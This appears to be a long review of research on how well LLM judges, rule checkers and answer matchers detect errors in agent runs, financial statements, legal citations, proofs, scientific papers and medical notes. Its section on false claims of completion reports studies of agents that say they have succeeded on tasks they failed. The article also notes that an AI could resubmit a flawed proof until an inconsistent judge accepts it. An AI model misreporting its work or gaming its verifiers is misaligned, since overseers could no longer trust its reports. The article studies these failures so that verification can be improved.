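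When GPT-4 flagged an answer on this task as wrong, it was right at least 95% of the time. Weaker models raised false alarms much more often. Llama 2 70B caught 83% of the faulty answers, but its precision implies that it also flagged roughly 85% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Kamoi and colleagues tried sampling each judge several times, polling several models and writing out the evaluation steps, but none of these methods helped.

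Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, have since done much better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested them on BIG-Bench Mistake, an older benchmark in which a model has to find the first wrong step in solutions to puzzles such as word sorting. Ordinary models did poorly on every task, while reasoning models came close to a perfect score on some. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) used errors closer to real work. GPT-5, running as an agent that could search and open court opinions, found more than 80% of misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half.

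### Errors planted in hospital records

In a clinical experiment, Ghafouri measured recall by type of fault and type of verifier. The agents looked up test results and placed orders in MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system with 100 anonymised patients. Ghafouri took 193 runs that had passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule checker, and made 416 copies with one error inserted in each. When an edit changed a value mentioned in the final answer, such as a dose, Ghafouri changed the answer to match, so most of the faulty runs are internally consistent.

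Six open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged the faulty runs and their clean counterparts separately. They ranged from Qwen3 8B to gpt-oss 120B and included MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 that Google tuned for medicine. Each judge received four views of a run. The table gives the judges' average results when instructed to check every step.

| What the judge saw | Δ, fault leaves the answer unchanged | Δ, fault changes the answer | False alarms |
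|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus what the record system returned | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

The argument about views predicts the zero in the first row's unchanged-answer column. The second zero is more informative because there the fault did change what the judge saw. A wrong potassium level looks as plausible as the right one to a judge that can't look it up. The record system's responses gave the judge something to check the level against, and they also removed most of the false alarms. Changing the instructions had little effect by comparison, shifting Δ by at most 0.10 for a given view.

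With the full view, recall depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Planted fault | Runs | Benchmark grader | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
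| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Misreported figure | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| All faults | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

The grader's column looks best, but unlike the other two verifiers, the grader needs reference answers, which nobody has for a real patient. The judges were close to perfect on the first four faults, each of which puts one wrong item (a patient number, dose, unit or code) into an action. The one worrying exception was MedGemma, which missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none.

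These are good results for fairly small models, but the tasks were short (at most eight rounds), and nearly all the clean runs with medication orders were scripted. If faults were rare, a human would also need to check even the strongest judge's warnings. Ghafouri calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of those warnings would point to a real fault, and at 1% only a quarter would.

### Why misreported figures get through

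A majority of judges caught only 21 of 60 instances of the last fault in the table, where the agent gives a value that differs from the one in the record. This looks like the simplest comparison of all, since each judge is given both values.

Some judges noticed the mismatch and passed the run anyway. Ghafouri read 40 of the explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. The majority of judges missed 18 faults that Ghafouri's rules rated as capable of causing at least temporary harm, and all 18 were misreported figures. So although the judges had to decide whether a run was unsafe, leniency toward trivial slips doesn't explain their verdicts very well.

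Models that judge code also sometimes give verdicts that contradict their own explanations. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), 88% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's contradictory verdicts were approvals of code in which it had just pointed out defects. GPT-4o usually made the opposite error, rejecting code it had described favourably. Both models are old, but the pattern suggests that finding a defect and acting on it are partly separate steps, and that a system which reads only the verdict misses some of what the judge found.

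When the judge also saw the agent's reasoning, it did worse on misreported figures (Δ fell by 0.18, to 0.45), though the overall result stayed about the same. A plausible explanation is that the reasoning presents the wrong value as settled and the judge accepts it instead of going back to the record, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

Majority voting widened the gap. It raised recall to 100% on wrong units and codes, but lowered it to 35% on these faults, of which the average judge caught 49%. When most judges pass a faulty run, the vote discards the flags from the judges that caught the fault.

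The wording of the verifier's prompt probably matters too. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) studied false answers caused by a tool's misleading description of its own results. The verifiers rejected all 46 selected answers only when they received both the missing facts and a prompt asking whether the answer was correct. For misreported figures, this suggests asking the verifier directly whether every number matches its source, and not showing it the agent's reasoning.

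### What a rule checker and judges catch together

The rule checker and the judges in the clinical study missed largely different errors. The checker had no rule about codes, so it missed all 60 wrong codes, but a majority of judges caught each one. The judges sometimes overlooked that an agent had ignored a laboratory result or never placed an order, and the checker caught every such case. Ghafouri found that letting either the checker or a majority of judges stop a run would stop 97% of the faulty runs.

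We can work out what remains. For every fault type except misreported figures, one of the two caught 100%, so the 11 to 14 runs that slipped past both must all contain misreported figures. The pair therefore caught about four fifths of those. That is what one would expect if the two missed runs independently of each other:

combined recall = 1 − (1 − 0.70) × (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.81

This combination's false-alarm rate is less certain. If either verifier can stop a run, the combination raises the false alarms of both. The checker couldn't raise any in this test, because Ghafouri had chosen clean runs that it passed. The unedited runs offer some reassurance, since the checker flagged nine of the 587 that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In all nine, the agent was right not to place an order but hadn't looked up the result that would have justified this, which is a real lapse in procedure.

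Adding a second, inexpensive verifier of a different kind helped, but adding more judges did little. The judges' errors overlapped, so all six together reached a Δ of only about 0.85, compared with 0.81 for the best judge alone.

### Sums and links in financial statements

Panda (2026) found in *FINVERBENCH* that adding rules to a rule checker to catch the errors its existing rules don't cover can go badly wrong. The benchmark uses the published accounts of 43 large American companies. Each faulty copy has one figure changed by 0.5% to 20%, or slightly more in a few cases. Some changes break a sum within one statement. Others break a link between statements, for example by making net income differ between the income statement and the cash flow statement.

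A checker with 15 rules caught every broken link but only 31% of the broken sums, with no false alarms. Sums might seem easier to check because everything is on one page, but the checker missed any altered figure that no rule covered. When it tolerated only tiny discrepancies, the size of the error hardly mattered, and it caught a 0.5% change to a covered figure as easily as a 20% change.

The sums are harder to check because the statements in the test list the main items and leave out smaller ones, as summaries of accounts usually do. Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory come to $18.2 billion, while its total current assets are $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion is in items that the summary doesn't list, so the difference isn't an error. Links between statements avoid this problem because the same quantity appears twice and the two figures must be equal. When Panda doubled the number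 of rules to 30, recall and the false-alarm rate both rose to 100%.

Nine of the fourteen language models in the main comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, made the same mistake and flagged 95% to 100% of the correct statements. Panda checked GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 pointed to real but harmless discrepancies, like Cisco's. The false alarms were partly due to the prompt, which told the models to check sums that the visible items couldn't satisfy, and a different prompt might have changed the ranking. Strong models in 2024, such as GPT-4 on ReaLMistake, had almost the opposite problem of letting errors pass.

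The models that didn't flag everything tended to do well on the same kinds of errors as the checker. Gemma 3 27B caught 18 of 24 broken links but only 4 of 16 broken sums, and Llama 4 Maverick caught 21 and 7. Claude Sonnet 4 caught all 62 planted errors and passed all 43 correct statements, partly because the test accidentally made some errors easy to spot. Changing $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, and the decimals reveal the error in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the altered figures, Sonnet 4's recall fell to 79%, still with no false alarms.

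A verifier can easily compare two figures that should match when both are in view, but in a long document it must first find them. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted errors in Chinese financial documents. GPT-4o found 79% of surface slips, such as impossible dates, and 57% of errors that required reasoning across the document, such as growth given as 10.9% in the text and 5.7% in a later table. F1 scores fell from 40% to 17% as documents grew from about 2,500 words to 50,000. The tested models are old, so the size of the drop may be different for current ones.

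### The right case but the wrong page

Verifiers handle gross and subtle contradictions of the evidence very differently. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) corrupted citations from American court opinions and legal briefs in several ways. Some pointed to an unrelated case. In the hardest version, they named the right case but the wrong page. The models received the citing passage and the text of the cited page or case, and had to say whether the source supported the point.

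Across fourteen model configurations, recall was 93% to 100% on unrelated cases, but on wrong pages it was 37% to 61% for court opinions and 52% to 83% for briefs. When models missed a wrong page, it was usually because the page discussed the same topic. Wrong pages are hard to catch because they fail to support the claim but rarely contradict it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which tested seven models on another set of legal claims, also concluded that missing support is harder to detect than contradiction.

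For some models, high recall also came with many false alarms. GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, 60.6%, but it flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly as many wrong pages, 59.2%, and flagged only 11.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cautious, catching 36.5% of the wrong pages and flagging 4.1% of the valid citations. Explicitly telling the models to check for support on the cited page raised recall on court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also raised false alarms.

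Some apparent misses may not be errors, since a neighbouring page can support the same point. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time. The exact rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, but the disagreement is too small to explain a gap of this size.

### False claims of completion

Agents often fail at a task and then report success. These reports also contradict the evidence, which here is the state of the files, database or physical objects they were working on.

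Agents often report success on tasks they have failed. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 command-line tasks that an agent built on the model Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82% of its failed attempts and Codex at the end of 71%. Such claims can be partly true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done, but had uploaded them to a different branch from the one under review.

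Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether judges notice when an agent falsely claims success. The dataset contained 9,876 customer-service runs from τ²-bench by eight model families. In the airline and retail tasks, nearly half of the failed runs ended with a message claiming success. Five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read a sample of runs under several prompts. Advani scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random real success. As with D, chance is 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65 under any prompt, even when the prompt contained the full task specification.

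Confident language seems to be part of the cause. Three judges rated failed runs that ended in a claim of success as much more complete than failed runs that ended in an admission of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the best score, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message, and scored 0.58 with the message included.

A simple program that learned from word frequencies in labelled runs did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't been trained on. Advani also reports that if each method flags a tenth of the runs, the program catches 72% of false successes and the best judge only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge, because Advani's figures imply that about 45% of the runs in its sample were faulty, against about 7% in the program's (the share equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall). When 45% of runs are faulty, even a perfect judge that flags a tenth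 of all runs can catch only 22% of the faulty ones. AUROC doesn't depend on this share, so the program does seem to be better, though by much less than the catch rates suggest. It recognises how failed runs tend to read without verifying anything, and its average score fell to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

These weak results are surprising given the clinical study, where a majority of judges caught 90% of orders that the agent reported but never placed. One difference is that Ghafouri planted the clinical faults by deleting the order and leaving the claim, so a judge only had to notice that a short run contained no order. Advani's labels count any failed run that ends with a confident claim, which can include runs where the agent acted but got a detail wrong. The *Veritas* audit also found that τ²-bench's verifiers pass some faulty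 work, so some runs counted as successes may be failures. Neither point fully explains why the task specification helped so little.

Judges do better when they look at the result. In *RUIBench*, a fresh judge given only the final camera images recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. The agents had received the same images but made most of their claims without looking again. These recall figures don't show how many true claims such a judge would reject.

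*StateAct* (2026) builds this idea into an agent that operates a computer. When the agent tries to finish, a separate checker receives the original instruction and access to the machine. It doesn't see the agent's messages, plans or reasons for thinking it has finished, so confident wording can't influence its verdict. The checker has to find the file or database that the task was about, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. If something is missing, the agent has up to three rounds to fix it.

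### Correct answers in the wrong form

Some verifiers are small programs that extract a model's final answer and check whether it matches an answer key. Developers use them heavily in training and in mathematics benchmarks. These verifiers accept few wrong answers, but they reject many right ones because of how the model wrote them.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often matchers reject correct answers, without using human labels. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, so every rejection was a mistake. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers they were supposed to handle. Two of the four were different settings of the same software library, and they disagreed on half of the cases.

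With the library's default setting, white space and punctuation caused 93% of the wrongful rejections, and difficult mathematical notation caused few of them. These errors should be easy to fix, but until they are, two papers can report different scores for the same answers because of a setting that neither mentions. The acceptance rates don't translate directly into benchmark scores, since real models add stray line breaks less often than Xin did.

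One of the matchers also let wrong answers through, in a strangely regular way. It accepted a number if

|answer − key| ÷ |key| ≤ 0.0001

A relative tolerance of 0.0001 makes sense for rounded decimals, but it lets through wrong answers to questions that ask for a count. The matcher rejected every answer that was off by one when the key was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the key was 10,000 or more. For example, if the key is 10,000, an answer of 10,001 has a relative error of exactly 0.0001 and passes.

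Verifiers also lean towards rejection on real model outputs. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in training. Answer matchers typically had a false-alarm rate of 7% to 14% in mathematics and 42% to 65% on general science questions, where correct answers vary more in wording. An audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct.

Replacing the matcher with a language model can increase both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances. Gupta and Joshi cite results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a matcher rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model-based verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Combining the two works less well here than in the clinical study. Accepting an answer when either verifier accepts it would reduce wrongful rejections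 to about 1.7% if their errors are independent, but it would still let through 33.6% of wrong answers.

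## Can verifiers find a false step in a proof or a paper?

A program that compares final answers can't check a proof, because a proof has no final answer to compare. Its validity depends on its steps, and one false step can invalidate everything that relies on it. Problems with numerical answers have a milder form of this difficulty, because a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning.

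A verifier can judge an argument as a whole, judge each step, or find the first wrong step. The first error is the most useful one to know when repairing the argument, since later steps may be wrong only because they rely on it.

A bad step can be false or merely unjustified. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example of a false one from an AI's solution to an olympiad problem. The solution needed to know the size of the numbers r that satisfy

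rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

and it stated that all of them except r = 1 have an absolute value below 1. For k = 2 the equation is r² + r − 2 = 0, or (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, so r = −2 is a solution and the claim is false. The rest of that part of the solution depended on it.

An unjustified step may be true, but the argument hasn't established it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point, then claimed that it holds in general. The open-weight verifier Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the generalisation. A verifier can expose a false step with one counterexample, but to catch an unjustified step it has to notice that an argument is missing, even when it could supply that argument itself.

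A proof checker such as Lean catches both kinds of step in a formal proof, provided the formal statement matches what its author meant. Most proofs are written in ordinary language, though, and the verifier for those is usually a language model.

### Judging every step of an olympiad proof

Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent, mostly open-ended problems from ten mathematics competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. The researchers kept 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling every step, and reviewers went over the labels three times. A step failed if it was false, lacked adequate support, or built on an earlier mistake. By this strict standard, 42% of the steps were faulty.

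The benchmark's main score combines recall and the false-alarm rate:

balanced F1 = 2 × recall × (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall + 1 − false-alarm rate)

On a scale of 0 to 100, a verifier that passes everything scores 0 and one that flips a coin scores 50. In the first-error task, a verifier gets credit for a faulty solution only if it names the exact step where the solution first goes wrong. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, including these:

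| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weakest verifiers did worse than random guessing because they accepted nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's published scores imply that it caught about 14% of the faulty steps and flagged only about 2% of the correct ones.

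Verifiers look better at judging whole solutions than at locating false steps, partly because a faulty solution counts as caught if the verifier flags any step in it, even a sound one.

Some of these verifiers had scored much higher on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark that also tests whether a verifier can find the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, scored 78.3 there and 37.3 here. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. ProcessBench includes grade-school problems, its solutions come from weaker models, and only about 10% of its problems are open-ended. On the rest, a verifier that knows or can work out the answer can use it as a shortcut. Process reward models also tend to learn whether a step could still lead to the right answer, rather than whether the step is correct.

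Models from 2026 haven't clearly improved on GPT-5 at this task. When Wang and colleagues reran the original prompt with GPT-5.4, it scored 85.3, compared with 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own prompt, in which the model has to list specific defects, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Opus caught 62.5% of the faulty steps and, judging by its scores, flagged about 10% of the correct ones.

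It would be odd if Gemini 3.1 Pro were a worse verifier than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 83.1 with the original prompt, so the change of prompt may explain much of the gap. The answer key counts every step that depends on an earlier mistake as faulty, so a model that reports only the original mistake loses recall. But GPT-5.4 lost only 1.4 points when the prompt changed, so any such effect must vary a lot between models.

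Pandit and colleagues also tried asking for a verdict on every step and taking the first rejected step as the answer. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. Giving a verifier longer to reason helped more consistently, and raised gpt-oss-120B's step score from 61.5 to 74.6. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely improved the score.

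None of these scores measures whether the verifier's reasons are right. The verification test in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also compares each verifier's explanation and the error location it gives with those of human experts. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reached a balanced F1 of only 65.1 by this measure. The verifiers scored substantially higher when only their verdicts were graded. Their main weakness was again accepting flawed proofs.

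### Similar accuracy, less consistency

A proof judge needn't be as large as the model that wrote the proof. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Each judge gave one verdict per proof. The study scored the judges on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of correct proofs accepted. Random guessing would score 50%.

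Averaged over three prompts, scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models missed flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often on average, while false-alarm rates differed by only 1.1 points.

The smaller models were also much less consistent. Naik and colleagues gave each judge each proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The gap between smaller and frontier models reached about 25%. This inconsistency matters because an AI that can resubmit a flawed proof may eventually get it accepted.

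The prompt could matter more than the model. One of the three prompts, which required a strict step-by-step evaluation, cut the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 by 27.3%. With that prompt, most judges accepted almost no flawed proofs but also rejected many correct ones. Naik and colleagues suggest that a judge working step by step may overlook a later part of the proof that resolves an apparent problem.

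Two patterns recurred in the smaller models' explanations for accepting flawed proofs. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and accepted it. Sometimes it made up a missing justification and passed the proof as though the author had included it. The second pattern helps explain why unjustified steps are hard to catch, because a judge that is good at mathematics can fill a gap without treating it as a fault.

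One of their prompts makes use of this habit by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair took more than trivial work. An automated search produced this prompt and eleven others. For nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, at least one of the twelve led gpt-oss-120B to the right error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the right error in 108. These figures depend on an answer key that another model, GPT-5 Mini, wrote using reference solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of its entries.

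The twelve prompts flag too many correct proofs to be used as they are, with false-alarm rates of up to 37.3%. A second search therefore produced a panel of 12 calls, mixing general and specialised prompts, that accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it. The panel brought Qwen3.5-35B close to the frontier models, so its earlier misses were at least partly due to how it was prompted.

### False knowledge in a well-formed argument

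A judge can follow every inference in a proof and still accept a false theorem if one of the premises is false but sounds like established mathematics. Olympiad problems mostly draw on well-known results, but research proofs use more obscure ones, and the judge may not know these well enough to recognize a false one.

In the First Proof challenge, professional mathematicians set ten questions from their own unpublished work, and AI systems answered many of them with polished but wrong proofs. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash at three of the questions. They could not confirm that any citation was invented, but all eight attempts relied on an important claim without proper support.

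In one case, the model had to decide whether two probability measures were equivalent. It asserted an equivalence that fails in three dimensions and called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Its deduction from that claim was valid, but the answer was wrong because the claim was false. A verifier that checks citations would miss the error because the model cited no source.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then built an audit that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and asks a language model whether the claim attached to each needs support. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. The other four contained no such phrases, but applied a real theorem or a valid formula in a setting where it doesn't hold. We can't tell from eight proofs by a mid-range model how common either pattern is, but the missed cases show why searching for suspicious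 wording won't be enough.

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (June 2026) tried a more demanding method on 21 AI-written proofs from the same challenge, 10 invalid and 11 valid. An AI agent expands each step in detail and sorts what the step relies on into statements from the proof itself, results from outside it, and routine background. Every outside result needs a proof or a precise source, and a check that its conditions hold in this case.

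The agent may call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error, such as a false statement or an invalid inference, and it must then re-examine that finding. It accepts the proof only when every step passes, and rejects it after five rounds without progress. A gap it can't close therefore counts against the proof, whereas an ordinary judge may pass over it.

Sun compared this with simpler ways of using similar models and ran each three times, so some of the averages aren't whole numbers. A rejection counted only if the verifier also correctly identified a faulty step.

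| Method | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 8 | 7.33 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, strict step checking | 10 | 8 |

Only the strict method caught the false step in the proof about the Euler characteristic, a whole number that describes the shape of a space. If one finite space covers another twice over, its Euler characteristic is twice as large. The proof stated this rule for a class of spaces that includes infinite ones, where it can fail. The rule then gave a value of 0 for a quantity already shown to be 1 or −1, which led to a contradiction. Every step after the false rule follows correctly. The other three methods accepted the proof every time.

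The strict method and reading one sentence at a time each classified 18 of 21 proofs correctly. The strict method caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. Sun attributes all three wrongful rejections to conventions that specialists leave unstated. In two of them, the agent objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal. The stated definition allows this, but experts in the field assume it doesn't happen. These were arguably real gaps, though not ones that would trouble a specialist.

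The test set is too small to settle much. A perfect 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true recall as low as 69% (at 95% confidence), and Sun picked some of the proofs because they were deceptive. The First Proof material is also public. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right from a short prompt that asked it to find flaws or nontrivial gaps, and Sun suspects that it had learned from published discussions of these proofs. Sun discarded any run whose log mentioned First Proof, but a model could have learned from those discussions in training without its log mentioning First Proof.

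*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that breaking up a proof helps. A language model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. Separate calls then check whether each argument leads from its premises to its conclusion, taking earlier results as given. A final call determines which of the reported problems matter.

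When a proof misstates one of its own results in a later step, the error is easier to notice if both versions appear together in one short module. In one olympiad proof, a lemma showed that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later step used the lemma as though it showed that all the nonzero members have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second.

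On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini and flagged a step if any of eight runs flagged it. Their modular method and an ordinary judge, also given eight runs, both found about 90% of the faulty steps, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. They also assembled a set of longer material, 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' writers had later corrected. On these papers, the modular method found significantly more of the errors than the judge did and again raised fewer flags that matched no known error, though some of those flags may point to real errors that nobody has reported.

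### Errors in scientific papers

In a scientific paper, a verifier also has to check figures, data and experimental methods. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 manuscripts with 91 real errors. Each error was serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, and the researchers who made it had acknowledged it. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors (recall), but only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error (precision).

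Results differed sharply by type of error. Of the 91 errors, 37 were in equations or proofs, 27 were duplicated figures, 18 were mismatched data, and the other nine involved statistics, reagents or experimental set-ups. Given four tries, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, found 44.4% of the duplicated figures but under 5% of the errors in equations and proofs.

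Newer models have exceeded the 21.1%, at least for mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them in a single call. Google's tool, which divides a paper into themed segments and spends more computing time on the difficult ones, found 89.7%.

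Jayaram and colleagues compare these results with SPOT's 21.1%, but the comparison exaggerates the progress. The 21.1% is o3's recall across all types of error, including the duplicated figures it never found. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The corrections were already public, so some may have been in Gemini's training data. The comparison between the single call and the full tool is fairer because both used the same model and grader. In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about maps between certain infinite-dimensional spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

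They did not report false alarms on this test, but a survey gives some idea of them. Before two computer science conferences, Google offered researchers a review of their submissions by earlier versions of the tool. Of those who answered the survey, 55.8% at the first conference and 64.8% at the second said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. False claims that a proof was wrong were among the most common complaints. But 11.6% and 35.4%, respectively, said the tool had found substantial gaps in their theory.

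The best-known low score on planted errors comes from *FLAWS*, which contains 713 altered copies of machine-learning papers, each with one planted error that undermines a main claim. Models could return up to ten suspect passages, ranked by importance. GPT-5 did best. It listed the error in 39.1% of cases and ranked it first in 9.0%. It found 44.0% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted and 30.9% of those it had planted itself. All these figures would be higher without the benchmark's filter against easy errors.

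GPT-5.5 has scored higher on similar tests. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, which covers eight academic fields, it found 59.8% of planted errors when it read each paper in one go. It found 71.6% when used inside OpenAIReview, a system that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. The biggest gain was on faulty reasoning, where recall rose from 36.8% to 68.4%. Recall rose less for small changes to formulas, probably because a verifier can often spot those without remembering earlier parts of the paper.

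Splitting a paper up doesn't always help, though. A rival system called "coarse" sends sections to separate agents, then has an editor merge and filter their comments. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it found 20.7% of the errors, while the same model found 31.0% in a single reading. The test doesn't isolate the cause, but the filter may well have removed correct findings along with the noise.

High recall on papers also tends to come with many comments. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, after a first set had proved too easy. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them but made 512 comments, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were right, and the original papers surely had faults of their own. Seven of the planted errors escaped every system tested, and Litvak had made each of these by deleting something from the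 paper instead of changing it.

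## Why do verifiers miss what has been left out?

Litvak's seven undetected deletions prove little by themselves, but larger tests have found that verifiers also overlook omissions in medical notes, answer keys and even plain lists of numbers.

The weakness is harmful where omissions are the most common error. This seems to be the case for AI scribes, which turn a recorded medical consultation into a draft note. In three audits that Fox and colleagues cite, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Developers often check these notes with an LLM judge that reads the transcript and the note. Fox and colleagues, whose company Composo runs such a judge, tested whether these judges can find a missing fact.

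### A note with a known gap

Comparing an AI's note with a clinician's can miss omissions, because clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues had language models check 98 notes written by clinicians, drawn from two public collections, against the transcripts. The models found material discrepancies in every note, on average about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other.

The researchers therefore started from the transcripts. Language models listed the facts established in each consultation, criticised the list, and corrected the clinician's note until it matched. The clean notes were these corrected notes and model-written notes for consultations the researchers had invented. Each was paired with a faulty copy containing one error. The main results use 495 of the original 500 pairs, because the other five came from consultations used for tuning. The faulty copy omits a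 fact in 293 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202.

Deleting a fact is harder than it sounds, because notes repeat themselves. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the attempts to delete every trace of a fact failed, mostly because a trace survived or the note no longer read naturally. Fox and colleagues ended up with three grades of omission:

- In 150 pairs, no mention of the fact remains.
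- In 86, a fragment of the statement or its immediate neighbour survives.
- In 57, the main statement is gone but a full restatement survives elsewhere. For example, a finding disappears from the examination section while the doctor's conclusion still cites it.

Eight judges then scored every note, all using the same GPT model, which had to answer without reasoning first. They differed in what they were prompted to check (only that the transcript supports everything in the note, or also that nothing important is missing), whether they gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether the result came from one answer or eight combined. D is the paired score introduced earlier, where chance is 0.5.

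| Told to check | Answer | Times asked | D, added or altered fact | D, omitted fact | Recall on omissions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Verdict | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Verdict | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support and completeness | Verdict | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Verdict | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
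| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
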